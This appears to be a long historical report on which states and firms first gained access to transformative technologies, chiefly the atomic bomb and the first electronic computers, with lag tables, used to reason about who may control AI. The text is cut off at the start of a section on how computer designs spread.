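# Who first gained access to transformative technologies, and what this implies for control of AI

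## What first access means and how a lead is measured

Nuclear weapons, electronic computers, modern cryptography, satellites and the internet changed how states fight and how people work, trade and communicate. Each began in very few hands and later spread, though at very different speeds and to very different people. Private companies now have the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. This report examines who gets a powerful technology first and for how long, and whether the record of older technologies helps predict who will control AI.

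The first to gain a technology may not end up in control. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison perhaps "won" that race, and he got rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Comparing such cases requires defining what counts as "first" and when a lead ends.

### Four meanings of "first"

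Different actors can be the first to have an idea, to build a working version, to use it effectively, and to be given access by its owner.

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Their discovery was the starting point for the atomic bomb, but Germany never had one. The United States built the first working bomb and tested it in 1945, after much more work. Ord's (2022) report on the bomb's development separately covers the basic physics, the scientists' estimates of what a bomb would cost and do, and the American decision about using it on Japan.

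Putting a technology to effective use can take longer still. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and over 80 per cent by 1930 (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, *General Purpose Technologies*, 1992). A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so factories had to group the machines around it. Small electric motors gave manufacturers cheaper power and also let them put each machine where the work required it. The firms that reorganised in this way were the first to use the motor effectively, regardless of who had invented it.

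The remaining route to first access is permission. Ferguson reports that on June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. If a company agrees, officials can examine its model before the public sees it, without having invented or built it.

First access means being the first able to use a working technology, whether by building it, buying it or getting permission from its owner. Having the idea first does not count, because an idea alone gives nobody a weapon or a product. The holder does not have to use the technology successfully, so an army that leaves a new machine in its crate still has first access to it.

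### Who the holder is

The holder is the actor with first access, which may be a state, a firm or another non-state actor. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford thesis on the politics of new technologies, defines the state as a country's national government, firms as the private companies that develop and deploy the technology, and researchers as people in universities and not-for-profit institutions. In this report, "non-state actor" is a wider category than "researchers" and includes lone campaigners and criminal groups as well as university laboratories.

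It matters whether a state or a firm holds the technology, because they want different things. In Leung's model, a state seeks economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers, while a firm seeks profit. A firm therefore has a continuing reason to sell the technology, even though selling ends its exclusive use. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued similarly in a guest note in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that a technology is more useful the more widely its owner can deploy it, so a small group with something new will usually sell or lease it to everyone else. The main exception he allows is war, when a sale may strengthen the enemy.

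In many cases a government pays for a technology and a university or company builds it, so it takes some care to say who held the result. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) attributes the rise of computing to fifty years of joint effort by American industry, universities and government. One product of that effort was the personal computer's graphical interface. SRI International, a Californian research institute, did some of the underlying research under a contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, about thirty years before such interfaces became common in the 1990s. *Funding a Revolution* also names Sun Microsystems and Netscape among the companies that built businesses on federally funded work.

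Leung saw this often enough to base a life-cycle model on it. Early on, nobody knows whether the research will be profitable, so private investors stay away and the state funds universities and its own laboratories. Once products appear, private money follows and firms pull ahead of both the state and the academics. Later, a few firms dominate the market, and the state moves to regulate them, often after an accident or a case of misuse. She drew the model partly from earlier scholarship and partly from what she calls general intuition, then compared it with three technologies. All three cases were in the United States, so the model may fit Soviet or Chinese history much less well.

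In a mixed case, the useful test is who could run the machine, or read the message, on the day it first worked. If a university builds a computer for an army and the army takes it away, the army is the holder. Who paid and who built it are also worth recording, because they often explain how the technology later spread.

### Three lags

The length of the first holder's lead depends on which group it is measured against. This report uses three lags, all starting on the day the first holder has a working version. The rival lag ends when a second, competing actor has the same capability. The commercial lag ends when private firms can buy, sell or run the technology for their own purposes. The public lag ends when ordinary people or organisations can use it without special permission.

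Suppose that an army laboratory invents a scanner that shows what lies underground. The dates below are made up.

| Year | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | An army laboratory in country A has a working scanner | The count starts |
| 1952 | Country B's army has one as good | Rival lag: 2 years |
| 1965 | Country A allows mining companies to buy scanners and run them | Commercial lag: 15 years |
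| 1980 | Anyone can buy a scanner in a shop, with no licence | Public lag: 30 years |

Country A had the technology two years before its enemy, which got it in 1952, and thirty years before its own citizens, who got it in 1980. A writer could accurately cite the first date to argue that monopolies on technology collapse quickly, or the second to argue that governments can keep dangerous things from the public.

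The rival lag can also be longer than the public lag. If a company built the scanner and put it on sale within a month, but competitors needed ten years to copy it, the public lag would be one month and the rival lag ten years. The commercial lag would be zero, because the company is itself a private firm. Everyone could own a scanner, but the company would control the supply. Customers don't count as rivals, because the company can raise the price or stop selling to them.

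The history of each of the five technologies ends with its three readings and the dates behind them. These numbers should be read with caution, partly because the leader keeps improving. On Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's figures, an integrated circuit held a handful of components in the early 1960s, over a hundred thousand in the early 1980s and a million by the early 1990s. A country that first made the chips of 1962 in 1982 would have closed a rival lag of twenty years, but it would still have been far behind the leader. A lag in years is therefore a poor measure of the gap in capability unless one knows how fast the technology is improving. According to Grace's summary of his work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom found that in some historical cases the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom added that if progress is accelerating, a project that starts only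 slightly behind may still be far inferior when the leader finishes.

Quantity and secrecy also complicate the measurement of a lead. American defence experts of the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pushed for a crash programme to close this "missile gap". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the National Intelligence Estimate of 1961, whose contents Daniel Ellsberg later revealed, put the Soviet force at four missiles on a single site, against about forty American ones. Both countries had the missile by then, so the rival lag was over, but the United States had about ten times as many. The experts had therefore been wrong about which country was ahead. People act on what they believe about a lead at the time, which may differ a good deal from the dates that historians later establish.

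### Diffusion, general-purpose technologies and decisive advantage

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first holder to others and through an economy. The three lags mark only when each new group first gains access, and diffusion continues long after that. In 1995, when anyone with the money could buy a personal computer, there were about 36 computers per 100 people in the United States and between four and five per 100 worldwide, according to figures from the National Research Council.

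Holders sometimes start the process on purpose. In the summer of 1946, the US Army and Navy sponsored a six-week course on designing electronic computers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School. According to History of Computer Communications, they did this because the military would need people who could design and build its future machines.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues, in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), that a nation's economic power depends less on developing a major technology first than on applying it broadly. *Engines of power*, a study of how electricity changed armed forces in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, finds that even a widely available technology can reinforce the existing military balance if the leading militaries have closer ties to a strong industrial base.

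A general-purpose technology is used in many industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, whose main modern example was the semiconductor chip. Chips perform binary logic, which is such a general function that as chips became cheaper, they replaced springs, gears and valves in products such as watches and car engines. A technology with so many uses has many potential buyers, which gives its holder more reason to sell it and makes it harder to keep from others.

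A decisive strategic advantage is much rarer than a lead. Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of advantage sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". What qualifies depends on the period. *Decisive strategic advantage*, on the EA Forum, points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. Ordinary superiority falls well short of the standard. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, by Mateusz, argues that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the outcome it wanted in any of them. Whether AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage is disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is among those who expect whoever leads in AI to gain a decisive military advantage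 (*The Free World Must Prevail*, Situational Awareness).

### Why these five technologies

This report covers these five technologies because people already cite them, or the wider classes they belong to, in arguments about AI. The sample is therefore biased toward famous cases.

The atomic bomb is the comparison that comes up most often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a number of studies of the years between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test, a period that serves as an implicit parallel to the present, when researchers expect much more powerful AI soon. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, also used the analogy when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Mateusz criticizes that proposal, but also cites the Manhattan Project and the space race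 as the clearest examples of one superpower's effort provoking another's.

Cryptography is a rival model for AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It suggests that governments might by default control AI much as they have controlled cryptography. Computers and the internet offer another comparison, as general-purpose technologies. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists digital technology and the internet beside steam engines and electricity, and Leung puts AI in the same class, adding that it matters to national security.

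The National Research Council distinguishes two ways of using the past to predict the future. In projection, forecasters extend a recent trend, assuming that conditions will stay much the same. In analogy, they assume a break with the recent past and look further back for a period that resembles the future they expect. Reasoning about AI from the history of the atomic bomb or the early internet is analogy, and it can mislead badly if the conditions that produced the earlier result are missing.

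Scholars disagree about which conditions carry over to AI. Leung rated nuclear technology high in economic value and relevance to security but low in generality, and left it out of her case studies. She studied cryptography, which she rated high on all three, and aerospace, which she rated nearly as high. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in the scale of what could go wrong, but not in how fast it spreads. Fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread at little cost once someone releases their weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

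## Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and no firm or non-state group has acquired one. The idea behind the bomb was much more widely shared. Five of the powers that fought the Second World War had some kind of atomic programme, and in 1941 the British understood how to make a bomb better than the Americans did.

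### From chain reaction to bomb programme

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If one neutron could make an atom release two more, those two could do the same to two other atoms, and the doubling would soon release an enormous amount of energy. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. Ord writes that Szilard gave it to the British Admiralty two years later to keep it secret.

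Szilard's reason for seeking a secret patent is disputed. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's summary in *New report* (2015) leaves open whether he was trying to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention. The patent achieved neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace he thinks Szilard wanted British officials to examine the idea and pay for research. The officials had some reason to ignore him, since the patent assumed a nuclear reaction that nobody had yet observed, and Szilard planned to begin looking for it with iridium, fifteen elements away from uranium.

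The missing reaction was fission, which the Berlin chemists found in uranium in December 1938 and published almost at once. Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that it might sustain a chain reaction. Szilard asked his colleagues to keep their results secret. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two papers in *Nature* in March and April 1939, the second showing by measurement that fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office started a project.

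Szilard had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish evidence that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The secrecy may have made little difference, because Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently never noticed it.

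Britain took the lead in bomb theory in early 1940. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. A French estimate from the year before was 44 tons. Frisch and Peierls also saw that the bomb would have to use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. The American programme missed this for two years, until the British explained it.

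In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee summarised the work in a report and sent it to Washington. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, eventually flew over to find out why nobody had answered. He convinced the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and the two pressed for a much larger effort.

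Popular accounts usually start the American bomb programme with the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Wellerstein told Grace that the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without the letter. Ord gives Szilard more credit, for getting the government involved at all, but the spending figures support Wellerstein's view. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Army engineers under General Leslie Groves took over in 1942, and the effort became the Manhattan Project.

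British scientists showed that an atomic bomb was feasible, but Britain did not build one during the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the British paused their own programme because they had more urgent uses for their resources, and joined the American one as a junior partner.

### What the bomb cost

From the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945, the American programme spent $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Ord puts peak spending, in 1944, at about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The whole sum would have paid for nine days of the war. In June 1944 contractors employed just over 125,000 people on the project, about one in every 500 American workers. Conditions were bad and many people left, so around half a million worked on it in total.

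All the scientific work on the Manhattan Project, including the design of the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico, came to about 8 per cent of the cost. Around two-thirds of the money went on building facilities and a third on running them. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where most of the plants separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, accounted for 60 per cent of the total. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so the Americans had to build enormous plants to separate it using the tiny difference in weight.

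The other route to a bomb was plutonium, which forms inside a reactor and which chemists can separate far more cheaply. The Army produced it at Hanford in Washington State, which took 20 per cent of the budget. The difficult part was building the bomb, because explosives had to crush a ball of the metal evenly from all sides, a technique called implosion. Ord doubts that the Americans could have managed this in time without three particular experts. The Americans pursued both routes at once and had a bomb of each type ready within days of each other.

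A lack of money does not explain why the other countries failed. Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it was short of physicists, partly because half of the German nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933 had emigrated, and its leaders never gave the bomb high priority. Japan had about 100 researchers on the problem, and the Soviet Union had about 20 in 1943. A government also had to commit the money before anyone could be sure that a bomb would work. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, asked for $400 million in late 1942 and expected bomb production to start around the beginning of 1945. His date was right to within about six months, but the project cost five times what he had asked for.

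Contractors' employees did most of the work on the Manhattan Project, so it was a joint effort of the kind Leung describes. But the state held the weapons, since the Army controlled the plants and the bombs, and no company could have kept or sold a bomb.

### How long Americans expected to be alone

American officials needed to know how long the United States would be the only country with the bomb, and they made many forecasts. Most of the forecasts below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* or Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), a history by a member of the CIA's history staff.

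| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science advisers | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| September 1945 | Groves | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | Five years, so about 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | Between 1950 and 1953 |
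| July 1948 | CIA analysts | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | CIA analysts | The same |

The Soviet test came five days after the last of these. A few weeks later, the CIA's director insisted, "I don't think we were taken by surprise" (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*).

Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer wait for a Soviet bomb, and that the shorter forecasts were closer to the truth. Groves knew more than anyone, including that an Anglo-American trust had bought up nearly all the world's known uranium. He was also an engineer, and he thought the hard part was the industry rather than the physics. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and considered them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos.

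Groves was right that uranium was a problem for the Soviets. High-grade ore was at least 50 per cent uranium, and theirs was often only 1 or 2 per cent. But they used this low-grade ore, from deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about, and took more uranium from defeated Germany. According to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, the Soviets got their first plutonium-producing reactor about a year earlier because of the German uranium.

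The CIA had evidence of the Soviet uranium supply but discounted it. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* recounts that in December 1946 an East German chemical engineer came forward in Berlin and reported that a plant in Bitterfeld had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. Within weeks the figure had risen to 30 tons a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only to make uranium metal, and the amount implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. CIA analysts discounted this because they trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed far too little Soviet ore to make that much uranium.

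The analysts also assumed the Soviets would move at the American pace. In 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one Fermi had started in Chicago in December 1942, and they counted forward from there. The American pace was a poor guide because the Soviets already knew a bomb would work and had spies inside the Manhattan Project. The analysts also did not allow for Stalin's power to direct the economy toward building the bomb, regardless of the hardship for an impoverished population. Gordin thinks this was the factor that Groves and everyone else had missed.

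### What the Soviets stole and what they built

The most valuable thing the Soviets learned was that a bomb was possible, and the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed this without any need for spies. A government no longer risked spending a fortune and ending up with nothing, because it knew the money would eventually produce a weapon. Stalin expanded the Soviet programme immediately.

The Americans then published a good deal about how they had built the bomb. The Smyth Report, released on August 12, 1945, described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Groves wanted it to establish publicly which facts were still secret, so that he could prosecute anyone who revealed them. The Soviets printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Zaidi and Dafoe call the report especially helpful to them, while Ord thinks it mostly confirmed what spies had already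 reported. The first edition contained a sentence about a fault that could shut down a reactor. Groves had it removed from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed the omission.

The spies supplied much more detail. In 1943 the Soviets learned from them that a reactor could run on natural uranium, which Soviet physicists had wrongly ruled out, and would produce plutonium for a bomb. By 1944 Kurchatov was reviewing batches of documents that ran to 3,000 pages. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain had sent to Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion design. David Greenglass, a machinist there, passed on information about the explosives that crushed the plutonium.

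Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviets usually run from one to two years. The longer figure rests mainly on their having learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. The estimates can't be tested, but they are useful for judging the forecasts. By these estimates, the Soviet bomb would have arrived in 1950 or 1951 without espionage. Bethe and Seitz would then have been about right, as would the range the CIA gave in 1946. The forecast Groves made in November 1945 would still have been wrong by nine years or more.

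Even with stolen documents, the Soviets had to find uranium ore across Central Asia and elsewhere, refine it, build reactors and set up a chemical industry, partly with equipment taken from Eastern Europe and with the help of German scientists. In 1946 they were still struggling to finish an experimental reactor. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. Gordin agrees that uranium and industry, the obstacles Groves had pointed to, slowed the Soviets most. Espionage helped them avoid some mistakes, but they spent most of the four years on construction.

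### Allies and later arrivals

Britain had helped to build the American bomb and expected to share the results. During the war Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed to go on cooperating, but they kept the agreement secret from most officials, and President Truman ignored it when he found out. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, and Congress was unwilling to share nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that August, put American nuclear work under a civilian commission and barred the government from passing on information about making weapons, even to allies.

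The British restarted their own programme and tested a bomb in October 1952. The Soviet Union, which had spied on the Manhattan Project, had the bomb three years before Britain, an ally that had worked on the project. The United States relaxed its law on sharing nuclear information in the 1950s and resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958. It later sold Britain Polaris missiles, so Britain gained access to long-range missiles by American permission.

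Ord gives the dates when the first five powers acquired each type of bomb, drawing on Bostrom's list of technology races.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

A fusion, or hydrogen, bomb can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its designers were among the first users of electronic computers. The United States had led the Soviet Union by four years with the fission bomb. Its lead with the fusion bomb was three years, if measured to the first true Soviet fusion bomb in 1955. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* cites the CIA's historians, who counted only nine months between the first American and Soviet tests, but the Soviet device they counted, tested in 1953, got most of its power from fission.

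### What the monopoly bought

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but having few bombs and limited means of delivering them restricted what it could achieve in that time. According to declassified American figures, it had two bombs at the end of 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stock at around seven at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949.

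Hardly anyone in Washington knew the size of the atomic stockpile. A war plan of January 1946 called for 98 bombs against 17 Soviet cities, with another 98 in reserve. None of the bases in such plans had storage for atomic bombs or the pits crews needed to load them into aircraft. The planners had little idea where the important Soviet targets were, and Soviet air defences were improving. When David Lilienthal, the chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, revealed the size of the stockpile in 1947, Truman was visibly shocked.

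Several US air force generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviets from getting the bomb. The newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop argued for preventive war, and the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum and launching atomic strikes on Soviet nuclear facilities if it refused. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist, urged the United States to threaten war.

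Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why it never happened. The American public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. The Red Army could probably have overrun Western Europe and held it for at least a year, and 13 bombs would not have prevented that. American officials were also so sure of a long monopoly that they saw no need to hurry. If they had known how close the Soviets were to a bomb, they might have taken the idea more seriously.

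The monopoly was not much use for threats either. Many American policymakers, at first including Truman's secretary of state, James Byrnes, thought of the bomb as "the winning weapon" and expected it to make the Soviets more obliging. By late 1945 Byrnes had concluded that it was not helping in negotiations with Moscow, and he switched to proposing international control. Vannevar Bush had told Truman that September that there was "no powder in the gun", since the United States could not draw it. Stalin does not appear to have been much afraid of the bomb, and he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly.

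It is harder to tell whether the bomb deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. American officials relied on it to do so because they had sent most of their army home. But CIA analysts at the time judged a Soviet attack unlikely anyway, and Steury writes that later research has supported them. The bomb's effect on Japan is also uncertain. The Soviet Union invaded Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bomb, and Japan announced its surrender six days later. Ord does not think anyone can say whether the invasion alone would have been enough to make Japan surrender.

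None of this comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, in large part because the stockpile was small. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. If the monopoly had lasted until then, as Groves expected, it might have given the United States a far greater advantage.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. The offer grew out of a report written that March by a group under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. Oppenheimer was the report's main scientific author. The group doubted that inspections alone could stop a country from secretly building bombs, so it wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The agency's facilities would be spread among countries so that no country would gain too much if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand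 over its own bombs and plants in stages. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article on the report, enforcement was to rest on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal, and Baruch changed it. His version provided for swift punishment of violators, possibly by atomic attack, and removed the veto that the Soviet Union could have used to block punishment. It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium and left mining to private industry. Baruch told the United Nations, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," when he presented the plan on June 14, 1946 (quoted in Williams, 2005).

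Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

The two sides could not agree on who would take the first risk. The United States would keep its bombs until the last stage, while the Soviets would reveal their uranium and facilities near the start. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both immediately. The Americans could then have abandoned the plan with a list of targets, so Moscow saw any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat.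 But if the Americans had disarmed first, they could not have known whether the Soviets were building a bomb, which they were.

Whether the offer was sincere is disputed, and the answer depends partly on whose offer is meant. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1970s study *The Baruch Plan* calls the offer an early and serious attempt at control. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch may have designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that Acheson, Lilienthal and their advisers believed in their scheme. They find much less sign of sincerity in Baruch, who preferred no deal to a compromise, and they cannot tell how committed Truman was in early 1946. They conclude that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda, while the Soviets were after propaganda and information about the American programme.

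A more generous plan would probably have failed as well. Stalin had committed in August 1945 to building a bomb and would not allow foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up the bomb. The talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949, according to the 2026 post *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The UN commission closed in 1952. In 1957 governments set up a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them.

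### Why so few states have the bomb

Once the Soviets had broken the monopoly, many people expected many more countries to build nuclear weapons. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only ten have built them: the five in the table above, then Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its bombs before 1991, which leaves nine.

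The main physical obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. The physics has been public for decades and the simplest uranium bomb is fairly easy to design, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either requires an enrichment plant or a reactor, which are large, expensive and hard to hide. This is the best explanation for why no terrorist group or company has built a bomb. Such a group would have to steal the material or get it from a government.

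Controlling uranium ore did not stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore at the end of the war, but lower-grade ore turned out to be plentiful. Enriching uranium has also become easier. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got gas centrifuges to work after the war, and Ord reports that these separate uranium about fifty times as efficiently as the other methods. The centrifuges needed only minor engineering improvements, and he thinks the Manhattan Project could have made them work. If cost alone explained why so few states have nuclear weapons, the number should have risen much faster after that.

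Politics must explain some of the difference. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but Israel, India and Pakistan never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb.

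It is hard to say how much proliferation the treaty itself prevented. Countries that didn't want the bomb gave up little by signing, and some that could have built one, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. The treaty probably helped by making a secret programme riskier and by giving each government some assurance about its neighbours. It has not stopped the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons. *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies for a Safer, More Peaceful World* (Glaser, 2025) noted that the number of nuclear weapons in the world is rising for the first time since the Cold War.

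### The three lags

| Lag | Reading | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lag | Four years and one month | American test, July 16, 1945; Soviet test, August 29, 1949 |
| Commercial lag | Still running after 81 years | No firm has been able to buy, sell or own a nuclear weapon |
| Public lag | Still running after 81 years | No private person or organisation has had access to one |

These readings are for the weapon, and reactors spread differently even though they use the same physics. Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, and in 1954 Congress allowed American companies to own and run reactors under licence, a commercial lag of about twelve years. A power company could sell electricity from a reactor to anyone, but the only plausible customers for a bomb were other governments, and the United States had strong reasons not to supply them.

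## The first electronic computers

The first electronic computers, like the atomic bomb, came out of secret, government-funded wartime work. A British tea company was running its own computer within eight years of the first one, whereas no company has ever owned an atomic bomb. By the mid-1960s, the US federal government had no more than a tenth of the country's computers.

### Three beginnings

Before the war, automatic calculators used relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Vacuum tubes have no moving parts and can switch a current far faster. Kenneth Flamm's *Military Roots* (1988), a history of the computer's wartime origins, describes two American machines that calculated with tubes, though neither was a programmable computer. By 1940 Joseph Desch and Robert Mumma had a prototype electronic calculator at National Cash Register (NCR), an office-machine company,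 and John Atanasoff had an electronic adder at Iowa State.

The German engineer Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer, the Z3, by May 1941, but it used relays and was not electronic. He had built his first machine in his parents' home with private money. A state aeronautics institute paid part of the cost of the Z3, his third, which read its program from punched film and ran at five to ten steps a second. When a colleague asked for government money to build an electronic successor, officials refused because they did not think it mattered to the war. An air raid destroyed the Z3 in 1943. The aircraft maker Henschel had ordered another machine, the Z4, but Zuse finished it only in April 1945, as Germany was collapsing. It was later lent to a university in Zurich.

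Colossus was the first working electronic computer. The German army enciphered its high-level teleprinter messages by machine, and the mathematician Max Newman set up a group at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, to attack them by machine. The group's first device compared two loops of paper tape, one with the message and one with the key, but the tapes kept falling out of step. Tommy Flowers and his colleagues at the Post Office Research Station then built Colossus, which replaced the key tape with electronic circuits. It was a specialised machine that counted how often a trial setting of the cipher machine produced a revealing pattern, and its operators set it up with switches and plugs. By the end of the war, Newman's section employed 26 codebreakers, 28 engineers and 273 women from the naval service.

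In the United States, John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert of the University of Pennsylvania proposed an electronic calculator in August 1942, but the Army ignored the proposal. It already had Desch and Mumma at NCR working on a calculator for artillery firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Late that year, despite the Army's protests, the Navy took over the NCR laboratory for codebreaking. The following spring the Army took up the Pennsylvania proposal and signed a contract within six weeks. *Military Roots* infers from these dates that the Navy's takeover led the Army to pay for ENIAC, the machine Eckert and Mauchly built.

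Leading scientists opposed the project. Vannevar Bush's wartime research office thought vacuum tubes too unreliable, and ENIAC needed almost 18,000 of them. Howard Aiken, who had designed a large relay calculator at Harvard, later argued that there would never be enough work for more than one or two such computers. ENIAC was ready for testing in November 1945, too late for the war. According to the National Research Council, its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

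| | Z3 | Colossus | ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working | May 1941 | December 1943 | November 1945 |
| Switches | 2,600 relays | About 1,600 tubes; 2,400 in the later model | Almost 18,000 tubes |
| Use | Engineering calculations | Breaking one German cipher | Any calculation, after rewiring |
| Number | One | Ten in use by May 1945 | One |
| Main funder | Zuse and backers, with some state help | British government | US Army |
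| Main users | Zuse and aircraft engineers | Bletchley Park | Army and weapons scientists |
| Made public | Little known abroad until after the war | Mid-1970s | February 1946 |

The British state therefore had first access to the electronic computer, and the US Army had first access to one that could do general calculations. The evidence suggests that private inventors and companies had the idea and some of the parts before the war, but that only governments were then willing to pay for a machine with thousands of tubes. In Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026), the historian Matthew Hersch makes the stronger claim that the digital electronic computer would not exist without American government support, but Britain's Colossus was working two years before ENIAC.

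### How the design spread

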